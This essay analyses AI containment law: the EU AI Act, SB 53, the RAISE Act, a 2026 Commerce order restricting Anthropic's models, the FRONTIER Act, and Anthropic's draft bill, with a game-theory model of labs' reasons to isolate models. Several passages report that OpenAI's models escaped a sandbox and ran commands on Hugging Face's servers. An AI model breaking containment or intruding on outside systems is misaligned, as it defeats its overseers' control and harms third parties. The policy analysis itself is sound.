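Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Each signatory states which attackers, including insiders, its security should withstand. The Code's suggested measures include sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Signatories may choose other measures that achieve the same goal, so the Code calls for some isolation but doesn't specify how strict it must be.

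The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Since August 2026, the European Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But RUSI points out that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it, and that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a research model that a lab never intends to sell.

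California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers internal models more clearly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer decides how strictly to isolate its models. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law requires no outside audit.

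OpenAI described its sandboxes in May 2026, and its models broke out of one that summer. Neither law had required anyone outside the company to test the sandboxes before the breakout.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to learning from near misses. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury or meets one of the law's other definitions of a reportable incident, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

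New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The department also enforces the state's MFA rule, so it has experience with companies that sometimes wrongly certify their own compliance.

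California's law and the EU's security duty were both in force when the 2026 incidents occurred. These rules may have prevented other incidents, but they did not ensure that labs' sandboxes worked.

### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order. Anthropic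 could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had said in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

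The order lasted 18 days. The department exempted some vetted users and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' nationality, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports. Collecting this information would have helped Anthropic comply with a narrower restriction.

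According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order was reportedly prompted by a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor and common to other companies' models. The government therefore acted in anticipation of misuse, more than five weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. But the order restricted only who could access the models. It didn't limit which systems the models could reach, so a model being tested in a badly configured sandbox could still have got out.

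### Why a lab hesitates to isolate its models alone

Isolation slows research, so a lab that adopts it alone may lose ground to less careful competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to isolate their training systems. Isolation costs a lab 2 units of profit, and a lab that isolates alone loses another 5 to its faster rival. Each lab's isolation is worth 3 to each lab, because a disaster at either one would bring lawsuits and restrictions on both.

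| One lab's gain | Its rival isolates | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| The lab isolates | 4 | −4 |
| The lab does not isolate | 8 | 0 |

Each lab gains 4 more by not isolating, whatever its rival does. So neither isolates and both gain 0, when each would gain 4 if both isolated. A rule requiring both to isolate changes this if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds 4. If inspectors catch only half of violators, the penalty itself must exceed 8.

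The example also shows why, without a rule, a lab may act alone only after a breach. The breach may raise the value the lab places on its own isolation from 3 to more than 7, which is enough to justify both the expense and the lost business.

Reputation could also make isolation worthwhile. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. It says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, if goodwill from recruits and customers reduced the loss to a rival from 5 to less than 1, a lab would gain by isolating its models even if its rival didn't. But recruits and customers can judge a published policy much more easily than the quality of a sandbox.

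Labs sometimes accept delays despite competition. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If so, the delay was proactive, though Anthropic's experience that summer may have made its managers more cautious.

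### Proposals for a common rule

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. In it, 1,324 AI company employees (as counted in Willison 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence that many employees fear the effects of competition, but what they requested would not require any lab to isolate a model.

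On 3 September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked for faster action, citing reports of AI agents hacking companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

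The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but a discussion draft had circulated in June, so the incident did not prompt it. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework would have to cover the security of weights and the decision whether to use a model internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so it could in principle make isolation one of them.

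The bill would provide much stronger checks than California's law. Every large developer would need an independent audit each year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need continuing assessments from a licensed organization with access to their staff and systems. These assessments would cover internal use.

The bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But it does not define "loss of control", so a lab could argue that unintended internet access with no damage does not count. Penalties for breaking the rules on frameworks, audits and reporting could reach $1 million a day for each violation. For a company that only just qualified as one of the largest, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about a fifth of its daily revenue.

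| Measure | Timing | Does it require isolation? | Models used only inside the lab | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Security duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Adequate security; the Code suggests sandboxes | Covered in part | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force before the incidents | No, a published plan | Covered | Attorney general, without compulsory audits | $1 million per violation |
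| New York's RAISE Act | Signed before the incidents, in force from January 2027 | No, a published plan | Covered | New state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Commerce Department order | June 2026, before the July disclosures | No, a limit on foreign users | Covered for foreign staff | Commerce Department | Export-control penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Drafted before the July disclosures, introduced just after | No, unless regulators add it | Covered | Auditors and licensed evaluators | $1 million per violation per day |

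Anthropic drafted a competing bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The company said the draft was based on proposals it had made since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

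Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but better on company security and on what happens when containment fails. The draft may therefore cover isolation more fully but be harder to enforce. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

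Amodei's plan of 30 November goes further than this draft. Stanton reports that Amodei wants compulsory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and government power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Labs would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. One of the plan's five principles would place outside evaluators in every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee, and they could test a sandbox from the inside. None of the five principles requires labs to isolate models.

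Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

### Objections and replies

Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown might help the leading company keep its position. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

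The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection by reserving its heaviest duties for the richest developers, so it would burden a small competitor less than Anthropic. The leaked draft gives critics better grounds for suspicion, because it would make Anthropic harder to regulate. It would also override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He added, in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the draft did not include everything the company wanted.

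The June order helps explain why Anthropic wants a court involved. According to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, the company said at the time that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law, and that the order did not meet this standard. The complaint is reasonable, since the order was unpublished, but a court case may be too slow when containment fails. In July, OpenAI's models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers within three days of regaining internet access. On the known facts, that intrusion was far below the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so under the draft the government could have stopped the tests only by showing that something far worse was imminent.

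Weak enforcement is a problem for both bills. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that self-certified auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Insurers competed in a similar way in the 2010s by relaxing their security questions. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by licensing evaluators and requiring them to be independent of the industry. It would also let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders restricting models inside a lab, but the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that the bill sets up a proper office to do the work. If the bill became law in January 2027, developers would not have to publish their first frameworks until January 2028.

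Opponents also fear that rules in one country would give foreign companies the lead. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes an analyst who warned that sweeping restrictions could push innovation offshore while China advanced. In the two-lab example, a foreign competitor not bound by the rule might take 3 from each lab, reducing each lab's gain from 4 to 1. If it took 5, each lab would lose 1, although the public might still be better off.

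According to Stanton, Amodei's reply is to combine domestic rules with limits on China's access to chips and data centers, and with strong security for model weights. This reply works better for securing weights than for cutting a model off from the live internet during training. Securing weights slows a lab's research, but it also stops a foreign competitor from stealing the finished model. Cutting off internet access does much less to protect the lab's lead, so a lab has more reason to resist it unless its foreign competitors adopt the same restriction.
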